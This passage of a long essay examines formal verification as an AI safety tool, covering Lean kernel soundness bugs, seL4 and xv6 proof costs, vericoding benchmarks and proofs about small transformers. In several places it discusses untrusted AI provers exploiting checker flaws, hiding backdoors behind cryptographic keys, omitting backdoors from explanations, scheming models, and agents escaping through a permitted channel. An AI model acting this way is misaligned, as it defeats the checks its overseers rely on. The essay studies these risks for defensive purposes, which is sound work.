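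In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, described a very short false proof of the theorem. The proof used an optional Lean feature that accepts results from compiled code, and the compiled version of one library function gave a different answer from its logical definition. The kernel was not at fault this time. Lean reports the use of this feature as an extra axiom, so the axiom check in Claude's build would have rejected the proof. The developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

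| What failed | Release with the fix | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel check that a program in the same process could exploit | 22 July | Comparator |
| A missing check on data types (the Collatz "disproof") | 28 July | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier comparisons | 21 August | Nanoda |
| An incomplete test of whether a term is a proposition | 21 August | Probably lean4lean, another kernel, but not nanoda |
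| Memory management underneath the kernel | 21 August | Nanoda |
| Compiled code that disagreed with its definition | 14 September | The list of axioms |

None of this gives much reason to doubt Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Lean's notes on the September release, the errors that Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input, which ordinary source code would not contain by accident. Buzzard also reports that OpenAI's models examined the version of Lean that Anthropic used and found no soundness errors. Such errors matter more for a safety checker, because it must handle provers that might construct such input deliberately.

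The kernel also depends on other software, including GMP, a library Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP because older ones contain bugs that could produce incorrect results. Even if somebody proved the kernel's source code correct, a flaw in GMP, the compiler or the processor could still make the kernel accept a false proof.

Adding rules that shorten proofs, as some do for the pigeonhole principle, can make a checker less reliable because each rule is more code to get right. Lean's kernel has built-in support for complicated data types, which saves its users a great deal of work, and the Collatz error was in that code. Necula and Lee's five-page checker for packet filters had a much simpler job. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz affair, notes that people have also found soundness errors in Isabelle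 and many other proof assistants.

### Several checkers and one attacker

One defence is to require several checkers to agree. In June Lean listed its own kernel alongside the kernels nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn, and invited anyone to submit more. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has an error that its developers might never have noticed by running it alone.

How much a second checker helps depends on where the faulty proofs come from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two checkers accepts one in a thousand faulty proofs. If the faults are honest mistakes and the checkers fail independently, both will accept about one in a million. But an attacker who knows a flaw in each checker can write a proof that exploits both flaws, and both checkers will accept it every time. The Collatz "disproof" was such a proof. According to skybrian's excerpts, Kumar thinks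 the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's flaw.

The attacker may need only one flaw, because different checkers can share it. Part of lean4lean is a translation of the official kernel, so it inherited the Collatz error. Programmers who implement the same difficult rule separately can also make the same mistake. Nanoda was written separately, but it had the same flaw as Lean and so accepted one of the false proofs from August.

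A second checker still makes an attacker's job harder. Lean's notes for its 10 August release describe fixes for five definite soundness errors, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz "disproof". Comparator with only the official kernel would have stopped three of them. The other two could get past it unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

The repairs were fast, but the one-hour Collatz fix began only when Gopinathan reported the problem, and somebody who wanted to exploit a flaw would keep it secret. Mathematics can tolerate that because people can recheck a proof after the repair and withdraw the result if it fails. Rechecking doesn't help if a laboratory has already carried out a dangerous experiment because a checker accepted a false proof.

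The same AI models can also search for flaws on the defender's behalf, as Selsam's did. The defender can start before the checker goes into use, has the complete source code and can make each repair permanent. The September release also added several checks that go beyond the known errors, and the Lean FRO has promised to pay for more testing and more independent checkers. Nobody can tell from the list of repairs how many errors remain, and a prover more capable than the models that tested the checker might find one they missed.

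### One theorem per action

Hardly any action should need a proof as long as the one for Fermat's Last Theorem. The average theorem inside that proof is a more useful guide. Together with its lemmas, it has about 440 lines and takes 69 core-seconds to build. If every action needed a proof of that size, building the proofs for a million actions a day would occupy about 800 cores, or between eight and nine machines like the one in Anthropic's measurement. Writing the proofs at $10 each would cost $10 million a day. If old proofs covered 99 per cent of the actions, the cost would fall to $100,000 a day.

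On these figures, an operator could afford the checking long before it could afford the proofs. Delay is a separate problem, because 69 seconds on one core is acceptable for a bank transfer or a DNA order but too long for a car that needs to brake.

The prices also come from a favourable case, because the agents had a published argument to follow and Buzzard had put the odds that it was correct at 99.9 per cent before they started. A prover justifying a new action has no such argument. Some of the safety claims it tries to prove will be false, and those attempts will cost money too. AI can also prove important theorems that nobody had proved before, as it did with the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians had already stated that problem precisely in 1859.

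For most actions in the physical world, nobody has written down a comparable statement. Claude's definition of a modular curve could have been wrong without affecting the theorem, because its statement doesn't use modular curves. A statement that a robot will cross a yard without hitting anyone has to describe the robot, the yard and what counts as a collision. If the definition of a collision covers the robot's body but leaves out its arm, Lean and nanoda will accept a correct proof that the crossing is safe. Comparator can confirm that the prover didn't alter the statement, but a person has to notice that the arm is missing from the definition.

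## The seL4 operating-system kernel and software verified by AI

A program's inputs, outputs and memory have exact descriptions, so engineers can usually state what a program must do more precisely than what a robot must do. The classic measurement of what it then costs to prove such a statement comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel whose correctness proof a research group in Sydney completed in 2009. (This kind of kernel has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof checker such as Lean.)

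seL4 is a microkernel. It controls access to memory and processor time and passes messages between programs, while device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. It consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved its *functional correctness*, which means that everything the C code can do is something its formal specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes, that it never gets stuck in a loop and that no malformed input can take it over, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The proof covers every program that could run on the kernel, including malicious ones.

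The proof is 200,000 lines long and written for the proof assistant Isabelle. Printed out, it would fill about 3,500 pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort for this proof and several later ones:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
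| Reusable tools and proof libraries | 9 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving the C code correct | 11 |
| Proving that programs can't change data without permission | 0.6 |
| Proving that programs can't read data without permission | 3.4 |
| Extending the proof from C to machine code | 2 |

The kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel built with the same methods to cost $127 per line. They cite a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional high-level security certification, which provides weaker assurance.

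### Refinement

The correctness proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. They differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which chooses the thread (a running piece of a program) that gets the processor next.

1. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread that is ready to run, or to leave the processor idle.
2. The executable specification makes it search the queues from the highest priority to the lowest and take the first thread that is ready.
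3. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

A detailed description *refines* an abstract one if the abstract one allows everything the detailed one can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation R between the states of the two descriptions, for example between a linked list in memory and the set of threads it represents. They then showed for every operation that if R holds beforehand, every step of the detailed version matches a step the abstract version allows, and R holds again afterward. By induction, the two stay matched on runs of any length.

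Refinement means later proofs take less work. Many properties of the abstract specification automatically hold for the C code, so the team could prove them about the specification, which is much simpler. The proof that programs can't change data without permission took 7.4 person-months this way, about a tenth of what Klein and colleagues estimate a proof directly about the source code would have taken.

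Secrecy doesn't carry over so easily from the specification to the code. If the specification allows two results, the code may choose between them based on a secret, and a program that sees the result then learns something about the secret. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the specification and update the existing proofs, which took another 18.5 person-months.

### Where the work went

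The step from the abstract to the executable specification took 8 of the 11 person-years, and 80 per cent of that effort went into proving more than 150 invariants.

Memory reuse shows why they are needed. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it has to be sure that nothing in the block is still in use. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel checks a single pointer. In seL4 a program can use an object only if it holds a *capability*, a token that grants access, and the kernel keeps a tree recording which capabilities derive from which. The pointer shows whether the capability for the block has any descendants. This check is sufficient because of two invariants:

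- every object still in use has a capability somewhere;
- every capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability.

If the block's capability has no descendants, nothing in the block is in use. But both invariants must hold whenever the kernel makes this check, so the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves them, including operations unrelated to reusing memory.

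This also suggests that proof length should grow quadratically, since a system with n operations and n invariants has n² combinations to check. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found a quadratic relationship between the size of a formal statement and the size of its proof. Its data covered 15,018 lemmas, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

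Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, combine this quadratic relationship with two linear ones in the seL4 data. Code size grows in proportion to specification size, and effort in proportion to proof length. Together, the three relationships suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. But the quadratic fit is often much weaker unless needless detail is first removed from the statements, and the multiplier varies widely between projects. In a larger archive of Isabelle proofs, only about 50 of 200 entries fitted the pattern well, though software verification was strongly represented among them.

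Quadratic growth is much slower than the exponential lower bounds for resolution, but it still means a lot of work for large systems. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says a conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel. If the specification grew by the same factor, the seL4 team's 11 person-years would become 11 million. If engineers could divide the system into a thousand independent parts, each the size of seL4, the total would be 11,000 person-years. This is only an illustration, since real parts are never fully independent and somebody has to prove that they work together.

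### Why the proof-to-code ratio misleads

People often compare verification projects by the number of lines of proof per line of code, which is about 20 for seL4 and between 5 and 15 for several later systems. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a 2025 post on a blog about microkernels, argues that this ratio means very little, because it ignores how much the specification demands. Take a function that sorts a list. One could prove any of these:

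- The output has the right length and is in order. A function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass.
- In addition, every number in the output occurs in the input. A function that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would pass.
- In addition, every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. Only a correct sorting function passes.

The code is the same in all three cases, but each stronger specification needs a longer proof. A low ratio of proof to code may therefore mean that the prover is efficient or that it has proved very little. Rewarding a prover for short proofs would encourage weak specifications.

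### Designing the kernel for its proof

The seL4 team designed the kernel to make its proof manageable. For example, the kernel runs with interrupts, which are signals from devices that need immediate attention, mostly switched off, and it checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points. If an interrupt could arrive between any two instructions, the proof would have to cover what every interrupt handler might do at every point. Most operations are short enough that checking only at the chosen points causes little delay.

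The kernel also leaves decisions about allocating memory to programs outside it, so the proof has to show only that the allocation mechanism works. The programmers avoided some features of C as well, such as calls through function pointers. During the first refinement step, the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications, roughly half to fix bugs and the rest to make the proof easier. Even so, the kernel's message passing in 2009 was close in speed to that of the fastest comparable kernels.

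A design reduces proof effort the most when it avoids a difficulty altogether. The 2009 proof covers a single processor core, so it doesn't have to account for several cores changing the same memory at once. Heiser reports that in March 2026 the verification still applied only to single-core machines.

At first, the proof also depended on the compiler, the assembly code, the 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware all being correct. The later proof about machine code removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct. The proofs still depend on the hardware being correct, and they don't exclude timing leaks, where one program learns a secret from how long another takes. The maintainers of seL4 still run tests, partly to cover code that is only assumed to be correct.

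### The cost of changing verified code

The code has to change, and then so does the proof. Klein and colleagues recorded what several changes cost:

| Change | Making it | Repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | about a day | 2–3 days |
| A new call that combines existing calls | 1 day | less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 person-years |
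| A new kind of single-use capability | – | about 1 person-year |

Adding single-use capabilities to seL4 changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but repairing the proof took 17 per cent as much effort as the original proof. The kernel creates and deletes these capabilities during ordinary message passing, while the old invariants assumed that it created and deleted capabilities only under tight restrictions. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to the effort a repair takes, and an AI system that often modifies its own code could need large proof repairs after small edits. By 2026 the seL4 proofs had grown to well over a million lines.

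### Vericoding

People wrote the seL4 proofs. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (November 2025) presented measurements of how well language models could do such work. In *vericoding*, a person writes a formal specification, and a model writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it.

The measurements come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). One task represents whole numbers as lists of zeros and ones. The model must write a function that adds two such numbers, and prove that the result is always a valid list whose value is the sum of the two inputs. It may add helper functions and lemmas but may not change the specification. If the proof checker rejects an answer, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a limit of five attempts for most tasks. A script also checks for known tricks, such as telling the proof checker to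 assume something false.

Each language had more than 2,000 tasks in the main comparison.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The figures of 82, 44 and 27 per cent are the combined results of nine models. The languages also differ in what the user has to trust. Tegmark argues that a long proof is no obstacle, because a 300-line Python program can check it. Dafny and Verus, however, pass the logical conditions to automated solvers, which are much larger programs. The highest score therefore comes from a language whose results depend on more complex software than the checker Tegmark describes.

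Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful answers by hand. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original. Nearly a quarter of the sampled answers therefore proved something other than what people had intended.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and the benchmark itself showed rapid progress on an easier set of tasks, in which the Dafny program already exists and only the proof is missing. The success rate on those tasks rose from 68 to 96 per cent in little more than a year. But most of the benchmark's tasks take fewer than 100 lines to solve, and a function that adds two numbers involves nothing like seL4's 150 invariants.

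### From functions to whole systems

For a while, models did much worse on real systems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, a March 2026 paper, describes a theorem from seL4 that a person proved in three steps. Two reasoning models recognised what the theorem was about but could not correctly apply a tactic specific to such proofs. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues built a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust to test models on this kind of work.

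Six months later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) reported in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they had written a machine-checked proof of an entire kernel with the help of Claude agents. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system that students extend in laboratory exercises.

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
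| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines |
| Effort, including the framework | 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Level of the proof | C code | the bytes of the compiled kernel |
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Designed for verification | yes | no |

If both researchers worked full time for the 102 days, the proof took a little over half a person-year. It also covers difficulties that the seL4 team deliberately avoided, such as several cores sharing memory and interrupts arriving while the kernel is running.

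The main theorem describes what may appear on the console. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors, even after the power fails and returns. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem. Unlike the seL4 proofs, the theorem doesn't show that programs can't read each other's secrets.

People still did a good deal of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich set out the overall plan, helped design the intermediate specifications and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. They did not have to inspect the proofs, because Rocq (the new name of Coq) checks them. The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard formal model of the RISC-V processor, a model that the proof assumes is correct.

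The proof was much cheaper to produce but longer, with about 240 lines for every line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4. Much of the difference may come from lower-level detail, so the ratio is no better a measure of efficiency here than elsewhere, but a checker still has to process every line.

Other 2026 projects also report large savings in labor. *SafeJIT*, described in a November 2026 paper, is an engine that translates JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. Claude agents guided by one researcher wrote the engine and its proof, and the first version took about ten working days. The agents then added features on separate branches and merged each one only after updating the proof to cover it, a kind of repair that had taken the seL4 team person-years.

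*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a five-week project in which Hickey directed agents on work that ran from application code to a processor design sent for manufacture. Hickey argues that verification used to slow engineers down but now speeds them up, because one person can supervise many agents without reading their proofs. That person focuses on the statements being proved and the design.

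The 2025 post on proof-to-code ratios said a system comparable to seL4 was unlikely to be verified at much lower cost soon. These results make that prediction look too pessimistic, although xv6 is simpler than seL4 and lacks its secrecy proof.

### Bugs outside the proof

In Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of verified security software, and supervising it was 20 to 40 times cheaper than verifying software by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects, so it remains necessary to check what they cover.

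Ten AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post of April 2026, describes an attempt to break the library. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code had been verified, then gave it to a Claude agent, which ran more than 105 million tests with automatically varied inputs over about 19 hours.

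It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs. A ZIP file includes the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the actual file size. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes would crash the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, and it calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to 0 at 2^64. For n = 2^64 − 1 the sum is 23, so the runtime would reserve about 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, overwriting other memory. Lean's proof checker was not at fault, because the proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works, just as the first seL4 proof assumed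 that the compiler did.

A designer could remove both bugs by extending the proof to the archive reader and the runtime. The xv6 proof already extends to machine code. For software, then, it is often clear what remains unproved and how to prove it, even if doing so takes a lot of work.

### Actions that are not code

A proof about code covers every later run of that code. Heiser considers the effort behind seL4 justified only because so many systems can reuse the kernel, which now runs in mass-produced electric cars. An AI system's action may happen only once, and it often has no specification. An assistant's answer to a patient's question is a short text, but nobody has a formal rule that separates safe answers from dangerous ones. The answer's effect depends on the patient's illness, what the patient already believes and what they do next.

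In response, Tegmark proposes that people stop deploying the most powerful neural networks directly and instead use them to discover algorithms and write those algorithms as verified programs. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. That seems plausible for compression or route planning, where people can specify a correct result. For the patient's question, a more intelligent network would still need somebody to specify a good answer.

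Verified software can also confine an AI without a proof for each action, because the seL4 proof holds no matter what the programs running on the kernel do. In a US defence research programme, professional attackers received full control of a Linux system running on seL4 in an unmanned helicopter's mission computer. According to Klein and colleagues' 2017 paper, the attackers could not break out of the Linux system or disrupt the rest of the computer's software.

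However, such a kernel enforces permissions without checking how a program uses them. The agents that escaped in July 2026 left through a channel they were allowed to use. The xv6 theorem has the same limit. It guarantees that an unverified program run in the system's sandbox cannot corrupt the kernel, but it does not restrict what the program prints, so an AI in that sandbox could still give the patient dangerous advice.

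## Accuracy proofs for small transformers

A proof about an AI's own neural network could cover what the AI prints, which a proof about a kernel could not. Such a network is a short program that multiplies and adds its inputs using a long list of numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, so nobody starts out with an argument for why they work.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied whether somebody who understands a network's algorithm can prove the network accurate without running it on every input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm from the network's weights. They used networks small enough to study completely.

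### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network began from a different random start and had only one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much each number in the input contributes to the output. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

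The weights implement much the same algorithm in every network. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, and the network copies the number with the most weight to the output. If the input is 12, 40, 7 and 25, then 40 gets about 100 million times as much weight as 25.

An accuracy proof for one of these networks has two parts. The first is a program that reads the weights and computes a number b. The second is a mathematical argument, written by hand, that b is at most the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b.

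The written argument is short compared with the weights and is the same for every network, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the length of a record of the program's run, which they estimate by counting arithmetic operations. This measures the computation needed to check the proof. In Filan's *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast interview from March 2025, Gross said that he does not normally count the time people spend studying the network. The written argument also treats the weights as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Gross and colleagues left this gap in the proofs to later work.

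### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents 102 proof strategies. The simplest runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 140 trillion operations.

A much shorter proof, called cubic, uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average. In the earlier input 12, 40, 7, 25, the proof holds fixed the largest number, 40, and the last number, 25, where the network produces its answer. The 12 and the 7 may pull the output away from the right answer, but a mixture of the two can't pull it further than the worse of them would alone. So it is roughly enough to check inputs such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25, in which the remaining places hold the same number. The number of cases grows with the cube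 of the number of possible values, here 64, instead of its fourth power, and the exponent stays at three for longer lists.

Even shorter proofs split the calculation into pieces that each depend on at most two numbers rather than three, and take the worst case for each piece separately. Some also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and bound the error.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 networks |
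|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the correction described below | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |
| Quadratic, with two parts approximated | 2^21 (2 million) | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than a proof that runs the model on every input, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is only 16 times shorter than the cubic one and lowers that accuracy by another 25 points.

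Gross and colleagues double the sub-cubic bound with a correction that adds almost nothing to the proof's length. For example, the network's margin of safety might be f + g, where both terms depend on the same number y. When y = 1, f is 0 and g is 10, and when y = 2, f is 10 and g is 0, so the sum is always 10. A proof that minimises f and g separately arrives at 0, because it assumes y = 1 for f and y = 2 for g. The correction moves the part of g that depends mainly on y into f before taking the minimum, which recovers much of the loss. Gross and colleagues could do this because they had studied the weights and knew which terms barely vary.

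Even the cubic proof would be far too weak as a safety proof. On average, its bound leaves about 787,000 inputs on which a network might be wrong, though the networks are actually wrong on only about 13,000. A safety specification would usually forbid even one violation, and a network with 13,000 violations can't be proved to meet it. But the proof works case by case, so it identifies inputs for which the answer is certainly right. An operator could use the network for those inputs and something safer for the rest.

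The amount of computation saved grows with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks, on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average accuracy bound of 88.4 per cent.

### Where small errors accumulate

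The shortest proofs fail because of parts of the network that seem to do nothing. The attention between any two numbers comes from a table that is the product of four matrices. The main pattern in this table gives larger numbers more weight, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The remainder looks like noise and hardly affects the answers, but it isn't zero, so a proof has to bound it.

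Multiplying out the four matrices would show that the remainder stays small, but this requires too much computation for the shortest proofs. They instead bound the noise in each matrix and assume that it combines in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy bound is worthless. Similarly, the sum of 10,000 errors of size 0.01 with random signs is typically about 1, but the worst case is 100.

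Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. Gross told Filan that nearly all the work in these proofs goes into handling the errors, while the calculation for the idealised algorithm takes very little compute. He compared the problem to explaining how a person grows, where a complete explanation would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison.

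### From toy tasks to language models

The next such proofs concerned networks that add numbers on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Chun Hei Yip, Gross and two colleagues found that part of such a network approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles. Gross told Filan that the proof for this part is about as short as one could hope for, since it does little more than read each weight and each input once. The bounds were still loose, because nobody understood why the rectangles approximate the integral as well as they do.

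People had to write all of these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe what happens in every layer of the first as a combination of a few features. The proof assumes that the description is accurate and then bounds the error layer by layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l,

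where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 10 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to 10 million in the bound, even if the real layers hardly magnified it at all. For a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gives an informative bound within one type of layer but none for the whole model. A modified way of training the crosscoder reduces one source of error, the interaction between features, at a modest cost in accuracy.

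In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) obtained guarantees for single layers of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Researchers often study a more interpretable stand-in for a layer to infer what the model is computing. Ladner and Althoff bounded how far the stand-in's output can differ from the layer's when words are replaced with synonyms. Training the stand-in with the verifier in mind cut the bound at one layer by about 90 per cent. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20. This is partly because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to synonyms, and replacing one word with a synonym changes its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases. The verifier also doesn't yet scale to the full model, so these results don't guarantee anything about what GPT-2 writes.

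### What the hardness theorem implies

Complexity theory offers a more general reason for pessimism. Verifying properties of neural networks is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. In the form "no input violates the specification", it is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and at least as hard as everything else there. This is because a network can compute any logical formula. Let the inputs be 0 or 1, and let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, a function that many networks use. Then:

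- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

Combining these pieces turns any formula into a network of about the same size. If an output of 0 counts as a violation, the network has no violating input exactly when the formula is a tautology. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any formula is a tautology, which is impossible unless P = NP. If NP differs from coNP, Cook and Reckhow's theorem implies that no proof system has short proofs for all tautologies, so none has short proofs for all safe networks either.

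The theorem implies very little about any one trained network. It describes how the work required grows over an infinite family of networks, and the hard networks in that family were made by translating formulas, not by training. A particular network may have a short proof even if it has an astronomical number of inputs. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that can prove that, once a model has been given a certain fixed text, adding any further text up to a given length won't change its output. The number of possible additions grows exponentially with their length, but the algorithm's running time grows roughly with the cube of that length. They tested it on a single-layer transformer.

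The theorem doesn't show that large trained networks are easy to verify, either. The loose bounds for real networks are better evidence, and they are discouraging, though better methods could tighten them. An untrusted prover might also deliberately build a network that is hard to verify, for example by hiding a backdoor behind a cryptographic key. A checker that insists on a proof would reject that network.

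### The "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws the much stronger conclusion that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. It bases this on a proof that verification is coNP-complete, which uses the kind of translation just described. Checking could take that long, but the theorem doesn't show that it would for any system anyone has trained.

Yao also argues that tolerating a small rate of error doesn't help, but the theorem behind this claim covers only tolerances below the lowest possible non-zero error rate. If all n-bit inputs are equally likely, a single violating input gives an error rate of 2^−n. A tolerance below that allows no violations, so the problem is the same as with zero tolerance.

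Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from high-impact systems, and places that requirement in the intractable region. But one in a billion is below 2^−n only if n is at most 29, in which case there are no more than 537 million inputs and one can run them all. For longer inputs, the theorem doesn't apply to this tolerance. Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, however long the inputs are. Running that many tests is expensive but feasible for many systems.

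Random tests are not a proof, and they give little evidence about inputs chosen to cause a failure. Yao makes this point in defence of worst-case analysis, arguing that a highly capable system will look for the rare cases its designers missed. This is a good reason to want a guarantee for every input to a given network. But coNP-completeness describes how hard verification is for the worst network, so a designer can demand safety on every input and still choose a network whose proof is short. Yao lists this as one of three ways forward, limiting systems to a level of capability at which verification remains feasible.

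### Explanations in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the 151 networks, also doubts that proofs will scale, but for a different reason. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal because the notion of proof is too strict. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between the parts of a network, including coincidences that nobody has reason to expect. Proving that something has no hidden pattern is generally hard. The digits of π look random, for instance, but proving that they are evenly distributed seems out of reach.

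ARC proposes assuming there is no pattern until somebody points one out. A *heuristic explanation* is a best guess based on the structure found so far, such as the guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, Gabriel Wu wrote an explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

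ARC compares explanations using a method it calls surprise accounting, which adds two quantities measured in bits. The first is the number of coincidences the explanation has to point out, and the second is how surprising the behaviour remains given those coincidences. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 possible input combinations.

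| What somebody has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs counts as one bit, like a coin that lands heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces this to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per output. Describing the NOT gates takes 15 more bits, one for each pair of matching places in the two halves of the circuit, but on its own this reduces the bits per output very little. Seven more bits describe the AND and OR gates, which is enough to show that one half is the exact negation of the other, just as "not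 a, or not b" is the negation of "a and b". One of the two halves is therefore always true, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

This 23-bit explanation is also a proof, and it is far shorter than a list of 256 cases. The 107-bit explanations are not proofs. Someone who noticed only the OR gate would expect the circuit to output FALSE for 64 of the 256 inputs.

### What the checker gives up

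A correct proof stays correct despite later discoveries, but a heuristic explanation can change when somebody points out another pattern. That may be acceptable when researchers study their own model, but an untrusted prover could describe only the patterns that make an action look safe and leave out a backdoor. The checker's estimate would then be a reasonable conclusion from incomplete information. ARC hopes to search thoroughly enough to find every important pattern, and expects to need to build the explanation during training, partly to catch backdoors.

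The checker would also need fixed rules for judging estimates, as it has for proofs. ARC has tried to formalize the idea that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable. In *Research update*, its researchers reject their main candidate for this formal definition, a property they call accuracy, because they ran into obstacles even with small and simple sets of arguments. They leave open what should replace it.

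One objection to ARC's agenda concerns scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well for the time being. An explanation has limited room, so the search for one has to favour some facts about the model over others. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that scheming may not affect the model's measured performance, and sees no way for the search to explain it reliably without wasting room on everything else that doesn't affect performance. In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC replied that the organisation now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones. Another critic, commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, asked for a less ambitious programme that would test and improve the assumptions interpretability researchers already make. A respondent called this probably the best critique of the agenda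 so far.

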